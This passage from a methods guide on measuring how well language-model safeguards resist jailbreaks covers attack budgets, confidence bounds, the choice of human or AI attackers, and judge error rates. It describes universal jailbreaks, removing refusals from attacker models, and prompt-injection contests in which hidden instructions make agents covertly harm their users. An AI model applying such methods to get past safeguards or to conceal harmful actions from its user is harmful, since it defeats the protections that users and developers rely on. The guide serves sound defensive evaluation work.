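The novice and the skilled individual run out of accounts before they reach any other limit. The team can automate its attacks, so typing speed doesn't limit it, but it has only enough accounts for about 60,000 calls. On these assumptions, halving the price of calls would help none of the three, while a developer that banned accounts twice as fast would halve the number of calls each could make. The true numbers will differ between products, and attackers who know how bans work may avoid being banned.

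These budgets are for a whole project. A skilled individual who needs answers to 20 requests could use 100 calls on each, or use 1,900 looking for a universal jailbreak on one request and then reuse it on the rest. The tester should cover both by trying every request 100 times and a few requests 2,000 times.

The tester should also report calls, money and hours in separate columns so that readers can apply their own assumptions about an attacker's resources.

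### When every attempt fails

Sometimes no attack works. That doesn't make the success rate zero, but it does put a limit on how high the rate could be.

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

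The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The exact bound is 2.95% for *n* = 100 and 0.30% for *n* = 1,000. Zhang and colleagues give a higher figure of 3.6% for zero successes on 100 requests because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- **The trials are independent.** A thousand attempts that consist of ten tries at each of 100 requests are not a thousand independent trials. If 3% of all such requests always succeeded, a random sample of 100 would miss them about 5% of the time, and the extra tries wouldn't help. The safe bound is therefore still 3%, although it now applies to ASR@10 as well as ASR@1.
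- **The requests are a random sample of the ones that matter.** If the tester wrote only crude requests, the bound says nothing about subtle ones.
- **The judge misses no successes.** In the other direction, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would flag at least one in 100 for 63% of requests, a problem for the section on judging.
- **The real attacker is no better than the tester.** A new method could succeed straight away on a model that had survived every old one.

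Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound applies to a single attempt. Suppose a tester tries one dangerous request 1,000 times and fails every time. The chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The tester could rule out a success rate above 26% for an attacker with 100 attempts, and above 3% for one with ten.

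To show with 95% confidence that an attacker who makes *m* attempts at this request has less than a 5% chance of success, the tester needs to make about 58 × *m* attempts and see all of them fail. If the attacker makes 100 attempts, the tester needs about 5,800, which cost $117 at two cents each. If the attacker makes 2,000, the tester needs about 117,000, which cost about $2,300. Both tests are affordable with scripts, but a person sending one message a minute would need 97 hours for the smaller one and about 1,950 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, for the larger. A test with human attackers will therefore rarely support such a strong claim.

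The tester can drop the assumption that attempts are independent by treating a whole search as one trial. Attempts within a search can build on earlier ones, as long as each search starts afresh. If 59 searches of 100 attempts each all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of such a search succeeding is below 5%. This takes about as many calls as testing independent attempts, and it fits how attackers work.

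Llama 2's results at the start of this section show why the choice of trial matters. Zero successes from one response to each of 50 requests gives an upper bound of about 6% on ASR@1. That bound was probably correct for Llama 2, but its ASR@100 was still 50%.

### When to stop

Testers cannot continue until no further attack would ever succeed, and they don't need to, because attackers also stop. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes persistent attackers as being in a race, since they may give up or attract the attention of security staff before they find a model weak enough to break. The tester uses the attacker profile to estimate how long that race lasts, and this estimate sets the minimum budget for the test. The slope of the success curve then helps the tester decide whether to continue beyond that minimum.

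A success curve that looks almost flat on an ordinary graph can still rise substantially with a larger budget. In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, going from 900 to 1,000 attempts adds only 0.7 percentage points to the success rate, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another 13. It is better to look at the gain from each doubling of the budget. In this example, each doubling leads to success on about 7% of the requests that had failed until then, and that share stays nearly the same however long the test continues.

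Testers who stop when success becomes harder can also miss many successful attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one attack that revises its prompts step by step succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5. Of those successes, 247 came at the first step, and there were few new ones by the third. The study concludes that further steps bring diminishing returns, which is true of each individual step, but a tester who stopped after the first would have missed nearly half of the successes.

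A workable rule has four steps:

1. **Set the minimum before testing.** Turn the attacker profile into a number of calls, as in the table above, and decide how many would go to each request. Stop earlier only if the attacks have already refuted the claim.
2. **Check the last doubling.** When the test reaches the minimum, take the requests that had survived half the budget and work out what share of them broke in the second half. Compare it with a threshold chosen beforehand, such as 2%.
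3. **If the share is above the threshold, double the budget.** The extra calls will cost as much as all the calls so far. If that is too expensive, stop, but report that the curve was still rising.
4. **If the share is below the threshold, try a different kind of attack.** A level curve may only mean that the first attack has run out of variations. Stop if the new attack also levels off.

Suppose the attacker is the skilled individual with 100 calls for each request, and the tester has 200 requests. After 50 calls, 20 requests have broken. After 100 calls, three more have broken, which is 1.7% of the remaining 180. This meets the 2% threshold, but with so few breaks the true share could easily be 4%. To be 95% confident that the share is below 2%, the tester would need to see no new breaks among at least 149 surviving requests. Doubling the budget to 200 calls would take at most 17,700 more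 calls, or $354, and would be worth doing if the release decision depended on the answer.

If the simulated attacker is a funded team, the tester may not be able to afford even the minimum. Trying each of the 200 requests 3,000 times would cost up to $12,000 in calls, and the team's specialists would cost far more. If the tester stops at 300 calls per request, the measured result supports a claim about attackers who make up to 300 calls per request. The tester can also report a forecast for 3,000 calls, labelled as such, if the fitted distribution passes the check on the tester's own data.

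## Choosing human and AI attackers

Some attackers can do more than others with a hundred calls to the target model. A script sends the prompts on its list, while a specialist may use ninety calls to learn what triggers the filters and the last ten to get past them. The tester therefore has to choose the attacker as well as the budget. The costs below assume two cents per call to any model and $150 an hour for an expert.

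| Attacker | Finds | Tends to miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Known jailbreaks that still work | Anything new or designed for this target | $54 to send 2,700 attacks once |
| Attacker model | Variations on known methods, over many requests | Methods that take real insight into the safeguards | $800 for 100 tries at each of 200 requests |
| In-house experts | New methods and universal jailbreaks | Breadth, because a few people can cover only a few ideas | $1,000 for seven hours, $24,000 for a month |
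| Open competition | A wide variety of attacks, some by rare talents | Whatever the prizes don't reward | $40,000 to $172,000 in prizes, plus judging |

### What fixed attacks are good for

Fixed attack sets are cheap and give every model the same test. But a developer can train against any attack it has seen, and a real attacker will change an attack that fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. For most of these defences, the reported success rates of fixed or weak attacks had been near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A low success rate from a fixed set is therefore evidence only that the attacks in that set fail.

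That claim is still useful for regression testing, which checks that old jailbreaks haven't started working again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier test periods, then starting a new wave of red-teaming with its latest automated attackers. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If many of those jailbreaks were included because they had worked on Sol, the comparison is biased in Astra's favour.

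### Attacker models and the capability gap

Attacker models can adapt, but some do so better than others. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, drawn from 22 open-weight attackers and 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each pair, they tried four published attack methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and kept the best method's result. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

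An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve. It was low when the attacker was much less capable than the target, climbed steeply as the gap closed and levelled off once the attacker was well ahead. The median curve across targets is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

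where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The table applies it to the strongest attacker in the study, which scored about 62%, and to hypothetical newer models that score 80%.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |

Suppose a tester uses the same 62% attacker on last year's target and on this year's, which scores 80%. The success rate falls from 31% to 9%, but the curve predicts this fall from the wider gap, even if safeguards haven't improved. Someone with a newer attacker model would still succeed on 31% of requests. Attackers don't have to wait long for newer models. AISI's trends report cites outside estimates that open-source models are four to eight months behind proprietary ones, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals. It makes sense to run the old attacker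 for comparison with last year and a current one to estimate this year's risk.

The study also found that attack success correlated more strongly with the attacker model's exam scores in the social sciences than in science and engineering. This may be because jailbreaking is partly persuasion, so a model's coding scores may be a poor guide to its ability as an attacker. How well an attack method works also depends on the model running it. One multi-turn method did worse overall than two single-turn methods with the same number of calls, and Panfilov and colleagues attribute its earlier success to the powerful attacker model its inventors had used. Using a better model to score attempts during the attack hardly changed the success rate with 25 attempts, because the better scorer only helped to pick the most promising prompt.

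### How far to trust the curve

No attacker in the study scored above about 62% on the exam, so the last row of the table is an extrapolation. The exam score is also only a stand-in for attacking skill and the strength of safeguards. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. Panfilov and colleagues left them out when they calculated that target capability explained 83% of the variation in vulnerability (R² of 0.83). Better attack methods would shift the curve. A weak model trained specifically to jailbreak others might do far better than its exam score suggests, although attackers trained this way have often transferred poorly to newer targets.

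The forecast for human attackers is less reliable. Panfilov and colleagues treat a human red-teamer as a model that scores 89.8% on the exam, and predict that human success will decline as models pass that level. But they acknowledge that people can apply what they discover on one request to the next, which their automated attackers didn't do. AISI's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks in 2026, as described below.

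An R² of 0.83 also seems hard to square with AISI's 0.097 for the link between capability and robustness. There are several reasons why both could be right:

- **Range.** The study's models run from a Llama with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, while AISI compared models from a single competition for frontier agents. A strong relation over a wide range can almost disappear within a narrow one.
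- **Attackers.** AISI used attacks that people had devised and that had already worked on some model. If skilled people are well ahead of most targets, they are on the flat upper part of the curve, where a somewhat more capable target makes little difference.
- **Safeguards.** Developers put very different amounts of work into safeguards, and AISI thinks this mostly determines how strong they are. The four Llama outliers fit that explanation, and including them would have weakened the study's correlation too.

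*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly weak link in a later competition, with a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success (an R² of about 0.1). With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3, so the link could be strong or absent. The scaling study gives testers a reason to keep the attacker model up to date, and the competition results give them a reason not to assume that a more capable target needs less testing.

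### Hours of expert work

Experts are the best source of new attacks. In the 2024 study of multi-turn jailbreaks, skilled people did better than six automated attacks combined. AISI measures some safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes on one system and over 7 hours on another released six months later.

Each of those figures is a single team's time to a first success. If the experts were equally likely to succeed in any given minute, a single time of 7 hours would be compatible with an average of about 2 to 280 hours. Two equally strong systems would produce a gap this large, in this direction, about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

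The experts broke the first system with an attack that was already public but needed a new one for the second, which is better evidence than the hours they took that the safeguards had improved. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric" and says that AISI's own methods become more sophisticated whenever defenders make progress. If the team had improved over the six months, the hours would understate how much the safeguards had improved.

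The time a jailbreak takes also depends heavily on the topic and the developer. Davies describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from two developers took about 30 minutes and 5 hours. An evaluator who reports a time should therefore also state the topic, the type of access and who did the work. Better still, the evaluator should have several experts work separately and publish each expert's time, including the hours spent by those who failed.

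AISI's 2026 results are mostly about cyber misuse. According to The Decoder, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent settings.

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 allows a rough comparison of experts with automated search. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one let an attacker complete 10.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards, but none after OpenAI strengthened them. AISI's experts still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, which seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked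 to fix the ones AISI reported before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

The comparison is imperfect because AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and could see in real time how the filters labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this information, so "within hours" isn't an estimate of how long an outsider would need. But the results show that even an enormous jailbreak search can miss what a few well-informed people find quickly.

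Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. OpenAI likes to use teams that have worked on several launches because they already know its policies and safeguards. It also describes AISI's red-teaming of its biological safeguards, which began in May 2025, as a continuing project rather than a test for one launch. Returning testers save time but may repeat the same ideas, so adding somebody new each time is worthwhile.

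### Open competitions

Competitions bring in far more people than any evaluator could employ. Gray Swan and AISI ran one in spring 2025 and another in late 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* and Gray Swan's summary describe the first, and Dziemian and colleagues analysed the second.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
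| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Lowest success rate per attempt | 1.47% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate per attempt | 6.49% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Both competitions tested agents. In late 2025, participants hid instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code, and tried to make an agent harm its own user without revealing this in its final reply. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) explains that participants in the spring 2025 competition could also attack the agent by chatting with it. Neither competition measured how easily a user can get weapons advice from a chatbot.

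The prizes came to about $3 per success in the first competition and $5 in the second. In spring 2025, the money went to only 161 people, according to Gray Swan (2025).

The per-attempt rates also understate how vulnerable the models are to a determined attacker. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. For every model, successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that the crowd was running out of attacks. On the other hand, participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to find out or guess. They also had only one turn per attempt, so the results don't cover attacks that develop over a conversation.

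A crowd's results can depend on a few of its members. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, the largest in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five families, including the largest, each came from a single participant. Without those four people, the models might have looked noticeably safer. Repeating the competition helps, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds up to August 2026.

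The most useful finding for other testers may be that attacks that break a robust model often transfer to weaker ones, meaning they work on those models too. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, which is high because many attacks fail on a second try even against the model they originally broke. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. The spring competition had also found that attacks on robust models transferred well to weaker ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in the later data, attacks transferred from more robust models to less robust ones, "but not the other way around".

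The pattern has exceptions, since more than 10% of the attacks that had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5 also worked on the stronger Opus. Participants could also adapt attacks from one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Still, it is risky to develop attacks on a convenient open-weight model and then replay them on a well-defended one. If they all fail, it may be because the open-weight model didn't require strong attacks.

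The 2,679 attacks illustrate the danger of borrowing a fixed set. Only 2.5% worked on Opus, but only 44 of the 2,679 were first found by attacking Opus. A set assembled before anyone had attacked Opus would have made it look even safer. A tester who borrows a fixed set should find out which models its attacks originally broke, and prefer attacks that broke the most robust models. For chatbots, this is a reasonable precaution rather than an established result, because the evidence on how attacks transfer between models comes from agents.

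### A minimum mix for each attacker profile

The table returns to the three illustrative attackers and the call budgets worked out for them earlier. Each row adds to the one above.

| Profile | Minimum mix of attackers |
|---|---|
| Novice | A fixed set of jailbreaks that are public at the time of the test; a current attacker model that anyone can download, with 200 to 400 calls; about 30 real novices |
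| Skilled individual | The strongest downloadable attacker model, running at least two kinds of attack, with 2,000 calls; three experts who work separately for about 100 hours each |
| Funded team | Jailbreak specialists, subject specialists and engineers working together for a month, with automated attacks tuned to this product's safeguards; an open competition or bounty if the developer agrees |

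The novice gets an attacker model because a real beginner could download one. Calls to that model should count against the same budget as the novice's other attempts. For the skilled individual, three experts are enough to show whether their times differ widely, but if all three fail, the success rate among similar experts could still be as high as 63%. If ten experts all failed, that upper limit would fall to 26%. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows that expert guidance also helps automated searches find jailbreaks that work across several domains.

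Starting with the cheapest attackers makes sense because, if a public jailbreak already refutes the claim, the tester can save the experts for the next version.

### Checking that the attacker model does the work

Models with safety training typically refuse to help with red-teaming, which is why Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from all 22 of their attackers. A tester who leaves them in may mistake the attacker's refusals for the target's resistance. If the attacker refuses to work on 40 of 200 requests and succeeds on 32 of the other 160, the tester would report a success rate of 16%, although the attacker succeeded on 20% of the requests it tried. The 40 refused requests are also likely to be the most harmful, so the test would provide the least evidence about the most important cases.

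An attacker model may refuse without saying so by writing a milder version of the request, and the target may then answer a question that was never a concern. The tester should read a random sample of the attacker's messages in every category of request and count those that refuse, are empty or change the goal. If a sample of 100 messages contains none, the true share of such messages is probably below 3%.

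A second check is to run the same attacker on a helpful-only model, or on a weak open-weight model if the developer won't provide one. A competent attacker should succeed on nearly every request. If it fails on one, the attacker or the judge is probably at fault, and a failure on the same request against the real target would not be evidence of good safeguards.

If the AI attacker refuses, the tester can switch to an open-weight model without refusals and repeat the test. Removing refusals can make a model less capable, so the tester should measure its capability afterwards, as Panfilov and colleagues did. Human attackers should then handle any requests that the new attacker still avoids. If there is no time for that, the tester should leave those requests out of the success rate and list them as untested.

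## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

The judge's verdict on each response usually depends on whether the model complied, whether it answered the actual request, and whether the answer contains the harmful content in enough detail for someone to act on it.

A response can look like a successful attack without being one. It may agree enthusiastically and then give only safety advice. It may give working instructions for a different crime, which FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* counts as a failed attack because the attacker didn't get what they asked for. Or it may stay on topic but be too general to help anyone. A successful attack can also look like a refusal at first, when the response starts with an apology and then provides everything the attacker wanted.

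### Yes-or-no judges, rubrics and experts

The crudest judge is a program that searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every other response as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and wrote a warning to parents instead. The program wrongly counted the warning as a success because it contained no stock refusal phrase.

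A yes-or-no judge is a language model that labels a response as complying with the request or not. It can wrongly label a response as compliant because it covers the same topic as the request. In another of Davis and colleagues' examples, the judge marked an attack as successful when the request was for help with mining cryptocurrency on hijacked devices and the response explained how to investigate a compromised wallet.

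A scored rubric divides the verdict into parts, such as how specific the answer is, but the result still depends on the model that applies it. Davis and colleagues measured one attack's success rate with three small judging models. The rate ranged from 6% to 88% when the models answered a yes-or-no question, and from 22% to 50% when they used a rubric. Each judging model also guided the attack in its own run, so part of the spread may come from real differences between the responses.

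They also compared the methods on a fixed set of responses that people had labelled. On a scale from zero to one, the average error was 0.41 for the rubric, 0.39 for the yes-or-no judge and 0.30 for the search for refusal phrases. A rubric evidently doesn't improve on simpler methods if the judging model is too weak to apply it. They didn't test larger judges, which may do much better.

Judges can also err in opposite directions. *MultiBreak* compared two automated judges with human labels. One rarely flagged harmless answers but often disagreed with the human labels, while the other flagged many harmless answers as unsafe. A tester could therefore report a higher or lower success rate for the same responses depending on which judge they chose.

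Experts are the only judges here who can reliably tell whether a technical answer is correct, but paying them $150 an hour to read 20,000 responses, at 15 minutes each, would cost $750,000. Most tests can therefore use experts only to help write the requests and rubrics and to check a sample of the verdicts.

### FAR.AI's check of its own judge

FAR.AI used GPT-5.4 mini as a judge to score each response from zero to one on compliance, relevance to the attacker's request, and the share of a rubric's harmful content that it contains. A response counts as a successful attack only if it scores at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the rubric.

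FAR.AI built a separate rubric for each request, using answers from a jailbroken open-weight model. A good answer that takes a different approach could therefore score badly, and a response that repeats a mistake in the rubric could earn credit for it.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. After a review, the judge's labels matched the human labels on 89.0% of them. The judge wrongly flagged eight of the 354 responses that were not jailbreaks (a false-positive rate of 2.3%) and missed 58 of the 246 that were (a false-negative rate of 23.6%). The false-negative rate is probably higher largely because a response had to pass all three scores to count as a jailbreak. If each score independently passed 91% of true successes, only about 75% would pass all three.

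Before the review, the judge and the first person agreed on 86% of responses. The reviewers relabelled only the 84 responses on which they had disagreed, so the review could raise the agreement but not lower it. The judge still did nearly as well as a second person would have. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80, which implies that they gave the same label about 90% of the time.

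The 23.6% figure also depends on how FAR.AI chose the sample. Of the 600 responses, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FAR.AI balanced these so that the judge had flagged about half. Of the unflagged half, 28% were real jailbreaks. If that rate held in a test where the judge flagged only 5% of responses, there would be 19 unflagged responses for every flagged one, and the judge would miss about 85% of all real jailbreaks.

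The true figure is probably much lower for a well-defended model, because most of its unflagged responses will be plain refusals. The review found no real jailbreaks in the other 200 responses, a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which is consistent with this. But it also means the study can't show how often the judge misses a jailbreak of those two models.

### Correcting a success rate

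A tester who knows a judge's error rates can work back from the reported success rate to an estimate of the true one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

With FAR.AI's overall error rates, a reported 5% becomes (0.05 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236), or about 3.6%.

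When the reported rate is this low, the estimated true success rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. The 95% confidence interval for FAR.AI's false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, which would put the true success rate anywhere from 5.2% down to 0.8%. If the reported rate is below 2.3%, the formula gives a negative number, meaning false positives alone could explain every flagged response.

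The denominator measures the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a coin toss and 0.74 for FAR.AI's judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that corrected rates become unstable as this number falls, and that it can differ greatly between the models being judged. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology exam questions, it scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same judge error rates for both models ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

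Jailbreak judges can have the same weakness. The two described earlier, for example, often marked Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful. It is safer, then, to label responses from every model in the test. The tester could draw 100 flagged and 300 unflagged responses at random from each model. If 90 of the flagged and three of the unflagged responses from one model are real successes, and the judge flagged 5% of all that model's responses, its true rate is about 5% × 90% + 95% × 1%, or 5.5%. This method also avoids the problem with FAR.AI's balanced sample, because it weights the two groups by their actual sizes.

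### False positives over many attempts

ASR@B counts a request as broken after a single success, so every extra attempt adds another chance of a false positive. If no attack works and the judge wrongly flags each response with an independent probability of 2.3%, the share of requests with at least one flag is about 21% after ten attempts and about 90% after 100 (1 − 0.977^100).

Judging errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model tends to refuse the same request in similar ways, so false positives may cluster on a few requests. In the extreme case, the judge wrongly flags every response to 2.3% of requests and no others, so the false ASR@100 is only 2.3%. The tester can't tell where between 2.3% and 90% the figure lies without reading some of the flagged responses.

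*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that false positives from automated judges can change which attack looks best. Human labellers read 6,642 responses that a judge had flagged as harmful and agreed on only 1,437, about 22%. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of the responses, but this subset was harder than a typical sample because the original judge had flagged every response in it. The judges and target models were also fairly old.

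A second judge would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first judge's. If both have a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a response counts as a success only when both flag it, the false ASR@100 falls from 90% to about 5%. Running the same judge twice helps much less because it removes only random errors, and misleading wording will usually produce the same mistake both times.

Different judges often make the same mistakes too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With the same kind of correction as for attacks within one conversation, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000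 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

These weren't jailbreak verdicts, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a similar pattern for safety judges, which were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. If the false positives of two jailbreak judges also had a correlation of 0.39, requiring both to flag a response would lower the false ASR@100 only to about 61%. If each judge missed 23.6% of successes and their misses had the same correlation, requiring both would also raise the miss rate to about 35%.

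A person should therefore check the flagged responses before a request counts as broken. In a test with 100 attempts at each of 200 requests, a 2.3% false-positive rate produces about 460 false flags if no attack succeeds. Reading them at two minutes each takes about 15 hours. The reviewer can stop at the first confirmed success for each request.

The judge's misses matter less in this kind of test because a vulnerable request often succeeds more than once. If a request succeeds three times and the judge has an independent 23.6% chance of missing each success, it will miss all three only about 1.3% of the time.

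### Missed successes and the universal jailbreak threshold

Misses matter much more when the tester tries a jailbreak once per request and requires a high success rate, as FAR.AI does with its 75% threshold for universal jailbreaks. The table uses FAR.AI's error rates in each domain to show the success rate that would be reported for a jailbreak that always works, and the true success rate a jailbreak would need to average a reported 75%.

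| Domain | False positives | Missed successes | Reported rate if it always works | True rate needed to report 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.0% | 33.3% | 67% | Impossible |
| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% | 73% | Impossible |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% | 77% | 97% |
| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% | 81% | 92% |
| Cyber | 0.0% | 11.4% | 89% | 85% |

On these figures, a biological jailbreak that always worked would usually fall short of the threshold. FAR.AI tests each domain on 72 requests, so a jailbreak needs 54 reported successes. If the judge had a one-in-three chance of missing each true success, independently of the others, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would reach 54 only about 8% of the time. Finding no universal jailbreaks would then be much weaker evidence of good safeguards in biology than in cyber.

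This inference assumes that the judge misses strong and weak jailbreaks equally often. That may be wrong, because a strong jailbreak probably produces fuller answers, which would match more of the rubric. FAR.AI's appendix breaks down the misses by domain and by model but not by jailbreak strength, so it doesn't settle the question.

Some evidence suggests that strong jailbreaks are missed less often. Ten of the 500 jailbreaks an expert assembled for FAR.AI passed the biology threshold on Grok 4.3. If a perfect jailbreak had only an 8% chance of passing, ten passes would suggest that about 120 of the 500 were perfect, which is hard to believe. The biology miss rate is also uncertain, because it was estimated from only 60 real jailbreaks and has a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 46%. If the miss rate were 23%, a perfect jailbreak would score 77% and usually pass.

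If a jailbreak's reported rate is between, say, 50% and 75%, a tester can settle the matter by having people read all 72 responses. At 15 minutes each, that takes 18 hours per jailbreak. It would be worth doing before reporting that a domain has no universal jailbreaks.

### Whether the answer is any good

A verdict from FAR.AI's judge can be correct even when the answer being judged is inaccurate. The labellers were jailbreaking specialists rather than scientists. For technical requests, they checked whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, but not whether it was accurate.

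Accuracy matters because a jailbreak can make a model worse at its task. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke them. All the jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. On this evidence, a tester might reasonably discount many attacks that get past refusals as useless to the attacker.

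That discount looks much less safe for newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and measured the models' accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning level, lost only 7.7%. A model that normally scores 80% would score about 54% after the first loss and 74% after the second.

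The two studies are compatible. Many of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request in a code that weaker models often failed to decode. Zhu and colleagues also say the earlier study's losses ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. The most worrying attack for developers is an automated one that got past Anthropic's filters on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. It lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2% at the maximum reasoning level.

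Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making answers worse. That seems right for factual questions, and AISI's finding that its own universal jailbreaks yield nearly as accurate answers supports it. But the Anthropic study covers one developer's models and uses harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. It also reports the best of ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and set of questions, and an attacker without the correct answers couldn't easily tell which way was best.

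Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across models on the set that needed the most and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, even on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6.

Small losses in accuracy can also compound over a project. Suppose an attacker needs ten correct answers in a row, and a jailbreak lowers the model's accuracy on each from 90% to 83%. The chance of getting all ten right falls from 35% to about 16%, if errors are independent and the attacker can't spot them. An attacker who can check the answers and ask again would lose much less, so the same jailbreak may be more useful to an expert than to a novice.

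To measure how much a jailbreak reduces the model's accuracy, a tester can apply each successful jailbreak to harmless questions with known answers, matched as closely as possible to the harmful requests in subject, length and difficulty. The tester should report accuracy with and without the jailbreak next to the attack success rate. Multiplying accuracy by the success rate would hide the difference between a jailbreak that rarely works but gives excellent answers and one that always works but gives poor ones.

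## A complete test worked through: FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI tested whether fixed attacks could get four flagship models to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, gives enough detail about the requests, screening and costs to check much of the arithmetic.

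### The requests

FAR.AI assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half, called DeepHarm, ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, without stating a purpose. The other half, called Propensity, are less technical but make the harmful aim obvious. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of a domain's requests, so one that worked on all 36 from one set would still have to work on 18 from the other.

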